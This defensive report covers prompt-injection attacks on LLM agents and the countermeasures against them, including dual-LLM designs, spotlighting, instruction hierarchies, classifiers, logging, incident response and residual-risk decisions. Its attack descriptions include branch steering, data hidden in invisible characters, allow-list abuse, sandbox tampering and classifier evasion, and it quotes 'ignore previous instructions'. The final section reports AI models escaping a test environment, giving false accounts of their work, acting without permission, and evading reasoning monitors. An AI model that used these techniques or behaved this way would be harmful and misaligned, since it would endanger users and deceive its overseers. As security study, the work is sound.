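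Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes a related approach called type-directed privilege separation. An agent without privileges converts outside text into structured data of approved types, which exclude free text, and a privileged agent acts on the result. The method eliminates some forms of indirect injection in benchmarks. But developers have to design it separately for each application, and the privileged agent may do worse at its task because the conversion removes context.

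### Successors and products

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before every click, which would expose the planner to untrusted text. In this design, the planner writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for everything it predicts the screen might show. A quarantined model looks at the screen and answers questions such as "Is there a cookie notice?", and the interpreter uses the answer to select a branch.

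The plans became much more complicated, averaging about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models, a far greater loss than on AgentDojo.

The branches also made a new attack possible, which the researchers call branch steering. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Closing any cookie notice is part of the plan, so the agent clicks on the fake one and arrives at the attacker's website. The attack works without adding an instruction or making the agent depart from its plan.

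Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested branch steering attacks on 101 tasks in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. The attacks succeeded 94.4 per cent of the time against standard agents and 89.5 per cent against agents with a plain dual-LLM design, so isolating the planner hardly helped. The researchers' design, COBRA, also limits in advance which values and destinations each branch may use. It reduced the success rate to zero and kept 97 per cent of the agent's usefulness on harmless tasks. The researchers built both the defence and the benchmark, so the result needs confirmation from independent attempts to break COBRA.

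Agents that remember things between requests need a different extension, because a note planted through an email can stay in memory after the email is gone. *SPA* (2026) labels stored results so that restrictions on them still apply when a later request uses them, and it keeps the stored content itself away from the planner.

Other systems leave more of the agent unchanged. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a permissive form of tracking, which lets an agent process untrusted data and blocks only certain dangerous uses of it. Progent checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and inputs, and developers can add it without rebuilding the agent.

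*Adaptive Evaluation*, by the security company LaunchSafe, tested Progent on AgentDojo with a small open model. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time on average without Progent and 4.2 per cent with it. An attack designed to fool the LLM that writes Progent's rules succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time, but the researchers warn that this attack may have been weak, because disguising the harmful action as routine also made the agent less likely to carry it out. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent, and the agent needed about 15 times as many LLM calls per task.

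Published accounts of these designs in commercial products seem scarce. Sandboxes, which restrict the files and network connections a program can reach, are easier to find. The security company Sophos reports that OpenClaw can run its tools in a separate container for each session, but users have to switch this on, and according to OpenClaw's documentation the boundary is imperfect. A tool called nono uses the operating system's kernel to enforce a list of what the agent may access, and the model cannot override it. Such limits restrict what an attack can do on the user's machine, but they do little to prevent the agent from sending a harmful email through an account it is supposed to use.

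### When approved commands do harm

An allow-list names the commands or destinations that an agent may use and blocks everything else. It can fail because commands that are harmless alone can be harmful in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that may only find files and move them. An injection could make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive using only commands on the list.

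Fogel says that in some attacks allow-lists helped the attacker, because they had already approved the commands the attacker needed. An approved command may also run without asking the user, which can remove the only chance for a person to notice the attack. A better rule limits what a command can act on as well as which commands can run. For example, the software might let the agent move files only within the user's Downloads folder.

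Fogel also describes attacks in which an agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox. These attacks violate a requirement that dates from 1972, when James Anderson described the reference monitor, a mechanism that enforces an access policy. It must check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. A company can apply these tests to its own safeguards. If the mail assistant can edit the file that lists its permissions, that safeguard fails the tampering test, however strict the permissions are.

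### When people approve without reading

In difficult cases, both CaMeL and the Rule of Two depend on a person to approve each risky action. But people who see many requests tend to stop reading them. Willison points out that this can happen to anyone. Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, for example, fell for a phishing email in 2025 when he was tired from jet lag. Meta lists a user blindly confirming a warning as one way its Rule of Two can fail.

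Even a careful person can check only what the screen shows. In the Invariant Labs experiment with Cursor, the approval window did not display the stolen keys. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injected instruction could hide data in an email as invisible characters, so that the draft looks normal. They also note that reviewing a message is much harder through a voice assistant than on a desktop computer. With a coding agent, the harm may come after approval. The agent could write code that refers to a malicious software package, and the user may later install the package when the code won't run.

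An organisation can make approval more reliable by asking for it less often. If the software blocks most dangerous actions, the few remaining requests are more likely to get attention. Each request should show exactly what will happen, including the full recipient address and any attachments, and mark which parts came from an outsider. Software should remove invisible characters before the person sees the message, so that they approve exactly what is sent.

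### The mail assistant, redesigned

The invented company can combine several of these measures. Its new design starts from the rule that once the assistant has read outside mail, it can no longer send anything:

1. When the employee asks for help with the day's mail, the software starts a separate session for each outside email, so that one stranger's text cannot affect the answer to another.
2. Before it adds the email to the prompt, the software switches off sending, deleting, file search and web access for that session.
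3. The software looks up the sender in the customer database and adds that customer's delivery dates to the prompt. The model has no say in what the software looks up.
4. The model writes a summary and a draft reply. The software removes links, images and invisible characters, and addresses the draft to the customer's address in the database. Mail from an unknown sender gets no customer data.
5. The employee reads the draft beside the original email, corrects it if necessary, and sends it from the ordinary mail program.
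6. The software labels the summary and draft as outside text, so a later session that opens them loses the same permissions.

In Rule of Two terms, the assistant still reads untrusted text and has a little private data, but only a person can send its replies. An injected email can no longer make the assistant forward the mailbox or send copies of the attack to everyone in the contact list. It also can't make the assistant reveal the price list, because the list is never in the prompt. Hidden characters would be a minor threat even if the software missed some, since a reply to a customer can contain little that the customer isn't allowed to see.

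Other attacks still work:

| Attack | Why it still works | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| An email makes the summary false | The employee acts on the summary, so no rule about the assistant's tools applies | The employee checks the original before doing anything important |
| An email makes the summary leave out an urgent complaint | The software cannot tell what a good summary should include | The original stays in the inbox, marked unread |
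| An email puts a false promise in the draft | The employee may send the draft without reading it | The software shows the delivery dates from the database beside the draft |
| A criminal writes from a customer's hijacked account | The software recognises the address as the customer's | Only that customer's delivery dates are at risk |
| The employee pastes text from an email into a new request | The software treats the employee's request as trusted | The company trains staff to open the email in a restricted session instead |
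| Someone sends thousands of long emails | The assistant has to read each one | The daily spending limit stops the assistant |

False summaries may be the most serious of these, although Meta counts misinformation in an agent's answer among the less severe consequences of prompt injection. The harm depends on what the reader does next. For example, a fraudster's email could make the assistant report that a regular supplier has changed its bank account. An employee may trust the assistant more than a stranger making the same claim, and the summary can leave out signs of fraud such as a misspelt address. Requiring staff to telephone the supplier on a known number before changing payment details would stop this attack, whether the lie came from the email or the summary.

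With the redesign, a customer who used to get an answer within a minute also has to wait for the employee. The company can recover some of that speed with the action-selector pattern. For each email, a model with no tools would choose between "asks about a delivery date" and "anything else". If it chose the first, ordinary software would fill the date into a fixed reply and send it to the customer's address in the database. An injected email could then cause a customer to receive an unwanted message about their own order, but it could not change the message's wording or send it to anyone else.

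## Making attacks harder, detecting them and responding

An attacker can still make the redesigned mail assistant give an employee a false summary or put a false promise in a draft. The company can make such attacks fail more often, notice them sooner and respond faster. These measures give the company more time, but it still has no established control against the attacks.

### Marking untrusted text

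Spotlighting, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, comes from Microsoft. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. In each, the software marks the outside text, and the system prompt includes an instruction not to obey marked text.

- **Delimiting** puts a special symbol before and after the text.
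- **Datamarking** replaces every space in the text with a special symbol.
- **Encoding** rewrites the whole text in a scheme such as base64, which the model decodes as it reads.

The researchers wrote 1,000 documents containing an injection that told the model to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them with no defence, the attack worked more than half the time. Delimiting roughly halved that rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1 per cent, and encoding reduced it to zero. Datamarking did not lower the model's scores on four language benchmarks. GPT-3.5 Turbo performed much worse with encoding because it made decoding mistakes, though GPT-4 mostly handled encoded text well.

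All 1,000 attacks were variations on one simple attack, and none targeted the defence. Hines and colleagues point out ways round it. An attacker who knows the delimiters can include them in an email, and text without spaces gets no datamarks. If the encoding is a simple letter substitution, an attacker can write text that the software will turn into a plain instruction. The researchers therefore suggest choosing a new random marker for each request and placing it at random points.

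A random marker is hard to forge, but the model may still ignore it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that for any marking that keeps the content recoverable, a possible model exists that treats marked text exactly as it would treat the original. The protection therefore depends on how the model in use behaves. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, people produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting.

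It is also unclear why spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues thought that the marks made the boundary between sources clearer to the model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on Google's model, the marks worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection. The researchers expected breaking up tokens to be less effective in some languages.

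Marking helps even less when the user has asked the agent to act on a document's contents. In the banking tasks of *CounterSteer* (2026), users authorised the agent to make payments requested in a document, so an attack could look like ordinary payment data. Attacks on these tasks succeeded 85.0 per cent of the time with no defence and 69.4 per cent with spotlighting.

### Training models to rank instructions

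Developers can also train a model to give instructions from some sources priority over others. OpenAI's order puts system-level rules first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally the results of tools, such as an email the agent has fetched. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the ranking precisely. The model starts with every possible reply and works down the ranks. For each instruction, it keeps only the replies that satisfy it, or ignores the instruction if none would remain.

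Under this definition, a low-ranking instruction still applies unless it conflicts with a higher-ranking one. If the mail assistant's developers never mentioned the price list, a stranger's request for it would not conflict with any of their instructions, and a model that followed the ranking perfectly could send the list.

Researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5 Mini to follow the ranking. Each exercise contained a high-ranking rule that a short program could check, such as never revealing a PIN. An attacking LLM tested messages on GPT-5 Mini and revised them based on which ones made it break the rule. GPT-5 Mini earned a reward for keeping the rule. Some exercises used harmless requests that looked forbidden, to discourage the model from refusing everything. When the researchers left these out, the model's average score on harmless requests fell from 95.0 to 83.1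 per cent.

Training raised the score on OpenAI's static injection test from 44 to 100 per cent. For an adaptive test, the researchers paid 127 people to attack three versions of the system, with a bounty of usually $510 for each combination of system and task type:

| System | Tasks where an attack succeeded | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 32.8 | 1.5% |
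| GPT-5 Mini after training | 11.7% | 52.4 | 0.4% |
| The trained model with a second model checking its replies | 7.1% | 43.1 | 0.2% |

This is an improvement against people who were trying hard, but the tasks were of the same types as those in training. When the researchers trained an attacking LLM against the finished model, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing. The model's user preference score also fell from 46 to 40 per cent after training.

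The ranking works only if the software labels each source correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) warns that once untrusted text has a privileged label, the training makes the model give it more weight. Attackers have also forged such labels inside tool results. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models gave too much weight to the user's request even when the labels were correct.

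Red Hat objects that the model's developer fixes the ranking of sources during training, although the application's designer knows better which ones to trust. It prefers ASIDE, a technique that rotates the embeddings of any text the application labels as data. The same word is then represented by different numbers in the system prompt and in a stranger's email. Red Hat calls ASIDE promising but imperfect. Attention can still mix the two kinds of text, so the model may still follow instructions in text labeled as data, even though the label is harder to forge.

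### Phrase lists and classifiers

The simplest filter blocks any email that contains a phrase from a list, such as "ignore previous instructions". David C advises developers to be wary of this approach because there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack. The filter can also block a customer who writes "please ignore previous instructions and send twelve". A phrase list is best used temporarily, against a particular message that is already circulating.

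A classifier that separates harmful text from harmless text can recognise some harmful text even when it is reworded, because it has learned from many examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's system against jailbreaks, in which one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the reply as the model writes it. Developers describe which content is forbidden and which is allowed, and an LLM generates training examples from that description. To cover a new threat, developers can change the description and generate more examples.

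A classifier that checks every message has to be fast, so it is usually less capable than the model it protects. Red Hat points out that an attacker can therefore hide an instruction in a puzzle that the main model can solve and the classifier can't. A classifier as capable as the main model would make every request slower and more expensive. An output classifier also can't detect a false delivery date unless it has the true one to compare it with.

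### What to log

David C recommends logging inputs, outputs and tool calls, which may reveal attacks that prevention fails to stop. For each session, the mail assistant's log should also show where each part of the prompt came from, which version of the model was running, and whether the software allowed or refused each call.

Refused and failed tool calls deserve particular attention. An outsider usually doesn't know the names of an agent's tools or what inputs they need. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a contest to attack a simulated mail assistant, kept the tool names from participants. An attacker who guesses wrongly may cause the model to call a tool that doesn't exist, and the software will reject the call. In the redesigned mail assistant, sessions with outside mail have no tools, so any attempt to call one is suspicious.

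Attackers may need many such attempts. In campaigns of 500 rounds, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* found that the strongest defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then collapsed. A company that noticed the early rounds could have blocked the sender in time. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, recommend monitoring across batches of requests, because their automated attack was hard to stop in any one exchange but set off many alarms as it ran. However, an attacker who practises on the supplier's model from another account leaves no trace in the company's log.

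The company needs to know what normal use looks like before it can call anything suspicious. Tool calls also fail for innocent reasons, such as a software update that renames a tool. For the first few weeks, the team could record how many calls a typical session makes, which tools it uses, how often they fail and where it sends email. It should repeat this whenever the model or the tools change. Someone should also read a sample of the sessions, in case an attack is already under way and gets recorded as normal use.

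A full log contains customers' letters, contracts and employees' private messages, so a thief who gained access to it could steal them without attacking the assistant. The company can restrict access to the log and delete the full text after a few weeks, while keeping the shorter record of tool calls for a year. The company would then have less evidence if it discovered an attack months later.

A person reading logs the next morning may also be too late. According to Infosecurity Magazine's report of his talk, Fogel argues that monitoring has to be as fast as the agents because an attack can unfold in minutes. He recommends containing attacks in real time, with a way to stop the agent. The mail assistant's software could suspend a session after the first refused call and alert an employee. A false alarm would delay only one customer's reply.

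### Why most alarms may be false

Attacks are usually rare compared with normal messages, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the company receives 20,000 outside emails a week, and 10 contain an injection. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the injections and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless emails. It raises 9 true alarms and about 200 false ones, so about 4 per cent of the alarms are real. At five minutes each, checking them all takes more than 17 hours a week.

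The share of alarms that are real is

b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of emails that contain an injection (here 0.0005), s is the share of injections that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless emails that it wrongly flags. The table keeps the other invented numbers the same and changes only f:

| Harmless emails wrongly flagged | False alarms a week | Share of alarms that are real |
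|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 200 | 4.3% |
| 0.05% | 10 | 47% |

*LLMail-Inject* set its classifiers to wrongly flag less than 5 per cent of harmless messages. That is reasonable for a contest, but a rate near 5 per cent would overwhelm this company's staff. A higher threshold for flagging messages would produce fewer false alarms, but would usually miss more attacks.

The company can also combine signals. Suppose half of the injections cause a failed tool call, compared with 1 in 200 harmless emails, and these failures are independent of the detector's mistakes. If staff start with the flagged emails that also caused a failed tool call, they will find four or five attacks and about one false alarm. The other detected attacks will be among the remaining flagged emails, so staff can read those later but can't ignore them.

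### Responding to an attack that has no fix

Suppose the company later lets the assistant add meetings to an employee's calendar, even after it has read outside mail. An employee then finds a meeting she never asked for, with a link to a fake login page. The company has no way to make the model immune to the email that caused this, but it can respond in seven steps:

| Step | Evidence that should trigger it | What the company does |
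|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the attack | A credible report, or a tool call that nobody can explain | Replays the email 20 times on a test copy with the same model version |
| 2. Remove the tool or permission | One successful replay, or signs that harm is continuing | Switches off the calendar tool for every session with outside mail |
| 3. Preserve the logs | The same evidence as for step 2 | Stops routine deletion and copies the relevant records |
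| 4. Look for past use | A confirmed route from the email to the harm | Searches for all meetings that the assistant created after reading outside mail |
| 5. Add a narrow filter | A feature that the attack needs and normal mail rarely has | Blocks meetings that contain a link from an outside email |
| 6. Test variations | The filter stops the original and lets normal mail through | Changes the wording, the language, the position of the text and the tool |
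| 7. Restore access in stages | No variation has succeeded in a stated number of attempts | Switches the tool on for test accounts, then ten employees, then everyone |

If the assistant is still sending harmful messages, the company should switch off the calendar tool before confirming the cause, since losing it for a few hours does little damage. A single failed replay is only weak evidence against an injection, because injections do not work every time.

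In the fourth step, the company should search for the effect of the attack, because earlier emails may have used different words. If it finds other victims, it has to warn them and remove the false meetings. The filter needs an owner and a review date, because otherwise it may stay in place long after people have forgotten why it was added.

If no variation works in 300 independent attempts, the true success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as about 1 per cent. If one works, the company has blocked only one version of the attack and should keep the tool off until ordinary software can limit what the tool does. During the staged return, the company should go back to the second step if even one new case occurs.

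### Updating a defence from a few examples

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how quickly a defender can adapt to a new jailbreak. The experiments used six jailbreaking methods against three models protected by a classifier that checked prompts. After seeing a few successful examples of each method, the defender had an LLM write 1,000 similar attacks per method and used them to update the defence.

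The researchers compared five ways to do this:

- training the classifier further on the new examples
- showing the classifier the five most similar examples with each prompt
- training a simpler classifier on embeddings of the prompts
- having an LLM write text patterns to block
- adding a protective instruction to the user's prompt

Further training worked best. With one example of each method, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6 per cent for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6 per cent for variants that the defender had not seen. Without the additional examples, attacks succeeded about 12 per cent of the time across both kinds of test, compared with 1.3 per cent when the defender had all 1,000 per method. The text patterns also worked well against familiar attacks but lost much more of their effect against the variants, which is a weakness of phrase lists even when an LLM writes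 them.

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, though further training increased refusals only slightly. More importantly, the experiment assumed that the defender could identify successful jailbreaks afterwards, which is often the hardest part. The researchers chose the unseen variants in advance, so no attacker studied the updated defence and tried to beat it. They warn that a rapid response may be inadequate if a single harmful reply can cause serious damage, because the update comes after the first successful attack. The experiment tested only jailbreaks, so it does not show how well rapid response would work against injected emails.

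Anthropic has since reported a larger update to its own classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first looked for attacks that got past the old version. Some spread a harmful request across harmless text and had the model reassemble it. Others made the model replace sensitive words with innocent ones, so that the reply looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the reply.

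The researchers therefore built an "exchange" classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. This made the safeguards about 50 per cent more expensive to run. To save money, they added a cheaper classifier that screens everything and passes only about a tenth of the traffic to the stronger one. Paid testers then tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table counts attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them:

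| System | Serious weaknesses found | Queries by testers | Weaknesses per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, with separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 |

Finding two weaknesses in 226,000 queries could be luck, since testers would have found only about four at the old rate. A final version also uses the main model's internal numbers, which takes almost no extra computation. It flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, whereas the original system had refused 0.38 per cent. In 1,700 hours of testing this version, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions.

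These are Anthropic's own results. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The update made attacks rarer and reduced interference with ordinary users, but the classifier is still not an established control.

### Whether attacks have become more expensive

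In NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, Vassilev makes three recommendations based on his proof. Red teams should search constantly for new attacks, developers should keep updating guardrails against those attacks, and operators should plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He accepts that making attacks too expensive in this way may be expensive for defenders too.

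Some evidence suggests that attacks now take more effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. Part of the difference is that a publicly known attack worked on the first system, while the second required a new one. The results of Guo and colleagues also suggest that attacks take more effort. At a success rate of 1.5 per cent per attempt, an attacker needs about 67 attempts on average to succeed once, compared with 250 at 0.4 per cent and 500 at 0.2 per cent.

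The increase is uneven, however. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and basic, widely available attacks worked on some recent systems. Biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects, and requests on other subjects were often much easier to get through. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. Developers also can't repair a model whose parameters anyone can download, because they no longer control the copies.

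Automation may at the same time reduce the effort attackers need. The automated attacker in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses* extracted complete secrets from newer commercial models with roughly 3 per cent of the number of attacks used in an earlier contest, HackAPrompt. The attacks and models differed, so this comparison does not measure how fast that effort is falling, but it shows that counting human hours can overstate it.

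None of these studies compares the cost of an attack with what real attackers can spend or hope to gain. If an expert's time costs £100 an hour, seven hours cost £700, which a rival might pay for the mail assistant company's price list. An attacker who could reuse the exploit against other companies would pay less per target. Researchers could get better evidence by giving equally skilled attackers the same tools and budget every few months and recording the cost of each success, including computing. The company could then compare that figure with the value of what its assistant can reach.

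## Deciding whether to deploy with the gap still open

After a company has limited what an attack can do and made attacks harder, some risk remains, and someone has to decide whether to run the system anyway. The company can decide not to build it, build it but not release it, restrict its users or functions, transfer part of the risk, accept what is left, or combine several of these.

### The choices

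Not building the system is the only choice that avoids its risks completely, and it is easiest before anyone has written code or made promises to customers. It makes sense when even one successful attack would do intolerable harm and the system would be useless without the dangerous ability. David C writes in his NCSC post that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it "may not be a good use case ...". The company might still automate the task without an LLM. For example, a web form backed by an ordinary program could tell customers when their orders will ship, and nothing they typed in the order number box could make it email a price list.

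Withholding means finishing a system but not deploying it until a stated condition is met. This gives the company time to test and leaves it free to change its plans, but the money it has spent on the system earns nothing in the meantime. The condition has to be one that somebody can check, such as having the results of an adaptive test, because a company that waits until "prompt injection is solved" may wait forever.

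Restrictions preserve most of the benefit when a few functions or users account for most of the danger. The mail assistant's redesign restricted a function by removing the power to send mail. Restricting users works well against jailbreaks but does little against indirect prompt injection, because a stranger can still email a vetted employee.

A company can transfer some of the financial loss by buying insurance or by negotiating an agreement that the supplier will pay for certain failures. Insurance suits a loss that would cripple one company but could be absorbed by an insurer with many clients. However, an attack that works on one company's assistant may work on others built on the same model, so an insurer could face many claims at once and may exclude such attacks or charge heavily to cover them. Payment also can't make a leaked contract confidential again.

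Accepting the risk is reasonable when the remaining loss is small compared with the benefit and the person accepting the risk understands it. David C stresses that the people who own the risk need to know it will remain. A manager who believes the injection filter stops prompt injection hasn't accepted the residual risk, because they don't know it exists.

### What the mail assistant could lose

The invented company can compare designs by estimating the loss it should expect in a year:

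expected loss = hostile messages × success rate × loss per success

Suppose the company expects 400 hostile messages a year, and 0.5 per cent of them succeed. Each successful attack costs £200,000 if the assistant can send mail and files by itself, and £5,000 if it only drafts replies. The second column of results shows what would happen if an attacker found a reusable attack that raised the success rate to 20 per cent.

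| | 0.5% succeed | 20% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks a year | 2 | 80 |
| Expected loss if the assistant can send mail | £400,000 | £16 million |
| Expected loss if it only drafts | £10,000 | £400,000 |

The company loses no more from the drafting assistant under the reusable attack than from the sending assistant in an ordinary year. Halving the success rate would reduce the expected loss by as much as halving the loss per success. The company should still prefer to reduce the loss per success, because it knows much less about the success rate, which depends on what attackers invent next. The loss per success depends largely on which tools and files the company connects.

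The benefit of sending mail matters too. Suppose automatic replies are worth £600,000 a year more to the company than drafts. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, they add £390,000 to the expected loss, so sending looks worthwhile. The advantage disappears once the success rate passes about 0.77 per cent, because

400 × 0.0077 × £195,000 ≈ £600,000

where £195,000 is the difference in loss per success. If testers had made 600 independent attempts and succeeded three times, their best estimate would be 0.5 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be nearly 1.5 per cent. The test would not be precise enough to justify letting the assistant send mail, even if attackers never improved.

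A year without a successful attack after launch doesn't prove that the system is safe either. If each attack had a 0.5 per cent chance of success and attackers made 400 independent attempts in a year, the company would still have about a 13 per cent chance of seeing none succeed.

### Losses too large to average

An average can also hide the outcome that matters most. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that someone finds the reusable attack. The expected loss for the sending assistant is then

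0.95 × £400,000 + 0.05 × £16 million = £1.18 million

The company would probably never have a year like that. Most years would cost it around £400,000, and about one in twenty would cost around £16 million. If it had £5 million in reserve, a £16 million year would bankrupt it, and it would not have the later, cheaper years that bring down the average. The chance of at least one £16 million year in ten years is about 40 per cent.

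The company should therefore first work out the largest loss it could survive. It can then rule out any design that could plausibly lose more, and choose among the rest by expected cost and benefit. The same rule applies to harm that money can't repair. A hospital shouldn't accept a small chance of fatal insulin doses just because the average cost per patient is low.

The estimate of the worst case needs as much scrutiny as the success rate. If a flaw in the drafting assistant's software let it send mail, the £5,000 figure would no longer hold. Someone should therefore test whether the assistant can send mail before anyone relies on the calculation.

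### The residual-risk record

Whoever accepts a risk should write down what they accepted and why, because staff leave and systems change. An entry for the drafting assistant might look like this:

| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| The attack | An outside email puts a false promise in a draft, and the employee sends it |
| The evidence | Testers who knew the design succeeded in 3 of 600 attempts on the current model |
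| The missing control | No established control makes the model treat outside text only as data |
| The compensating controls | The assistant has no tools while it reads outside mail, and the employee sees the true delivery dates beside the draft |
| The accountable owner | The sales director, who can switch the assistant off |
| The expiry date | Six months after approval |
| Events that reopen the decision | A new model version, a new tool or data source, a successful attack, or more than 50 hostile messages in a month |
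| The test for closing the entry | An established control is in place, and two independent teams who know how it works have failed in 3,000 attempts |

The owner of the risk should be someone who benefits from the system and has the authority to stop it. If the security team owned the risk, it would answer for the damage while the sales department got the faster replies. A committee is also a poor owner, because each member can assume that someone else is watching.

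The expiry date forces a new decision even if nothing dramatic happens. The company can enforce it with ordinary software that switches the assistant off on that date unless the owner renews the approval. Renewal should require the owner to look at new evidence, or the owner will start renewing out of habit. The entry stays open after the expiry date, because time alone doesn't make the attack less likely to work.

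Reopening events cover changes that can't wait for that date. Reaching the threshold of 50 messages, for example, would show that the estimate of 400 a year was too low. A supplier's update should also reopen the decision, because the 600 attempts were on a model the company no longer uses.

### Plans of action and milestones

US federal agencies keep a separate document for unfinished security work, the plan of action and milestones (POA&M). NIST's control catalogue, the source of the codes in SAFE-AI's matrix, requires one under the code CA-05. The White House Office of Management and Budget set out the plan's main contents in 2001 guidance: each weakness, the office responsible for correcting it, the resources needed, a completion date and milestones. If the work runs late, the agency keeps the original date and records the change separately so that readers can see the delay.

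Under NIST's risk management process, a senior official called the authorising official reads the plan, a description of the system's controls and the results of testing them. The official then either refuses or authorises the system to operate, often for a limited period and with conditions. Other staff can prepare the documents, but the official can't delegate the decision to accept the risk.

A POA&M works best when someone knows how to correct the weakness. An agency can't set a date for discovering a control against prompt injection the way it can for installing a patch. The POA&M template from FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, covers a similar case. When only a supplier can fix a flaw, the cloud company marks it as a "vendor dependency" and must check with the supplier at least monthly. The check is useful while the supplier is working on a patch, but it could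 become a formality if nobody has one to offer.

The mail assistant's company could plan around milestones that it controls. The developers might finish extending the logs in January, outside testers might attack the current model in February, and the security team might review newly published defences in March, in time for the sales director's decision on renewal. Each task has an owner, a budget and a result someone can check. If the plan contained only the line "fix prompt injection by March", the company would have to keep postponing the date.

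### What OpenAI withheld in 2026

OpenAI's decisions about its Astra models show what withholding involves in practice. The models had two gaps, both different from the mail assistant's. No established control reliably keeps a model with advanced hacking skills from helping a criminal, or keeps an agent from going beyond what its user authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

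On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, but allowed work that met them to continue.

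OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the halt caused "great cost and delays" to research. The company had separately paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI also adopted a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if it sets off one of the most serious alarms and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

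By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company had restarted the large training run on 28 August and would release the model with its most advanced cyber functions restricted. Only a small group of testers would have access to these functions at first, and more defenders would get it later through the Daybreak Blue programme. According to Fortune (2026), the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI released the model generally on 3 September.

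A restriction of this kind is weaker than the one on the drafting assistant, because ordinary software can control which accounts get the more permissive version, but everyone else still uses a model that has the underlying skills. OpenAI relies on training, classifiers and monitoring to prevent misuse. In its tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and monitoring would have had to stop the other 8.5 per cent. These are candidate defences, and OpenAI accepts a residual risk when it releases the model with them.

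OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and scrapped its planned October release, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed on 28 September by Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Journal that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which measure whether a system does what people intend. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

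Jain described a trade-off in the Journal article, which Mint republished as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Developers want an agent to stay within its authority, but also to keep working when it meets an obstacle. That persistence makes the agent more useful for most tasks, but more dangerous when the obstacle is a security measure. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy", in OpenAI's terms, but worse at staying within its authority.

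Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, less than two months later. According to the model's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests.

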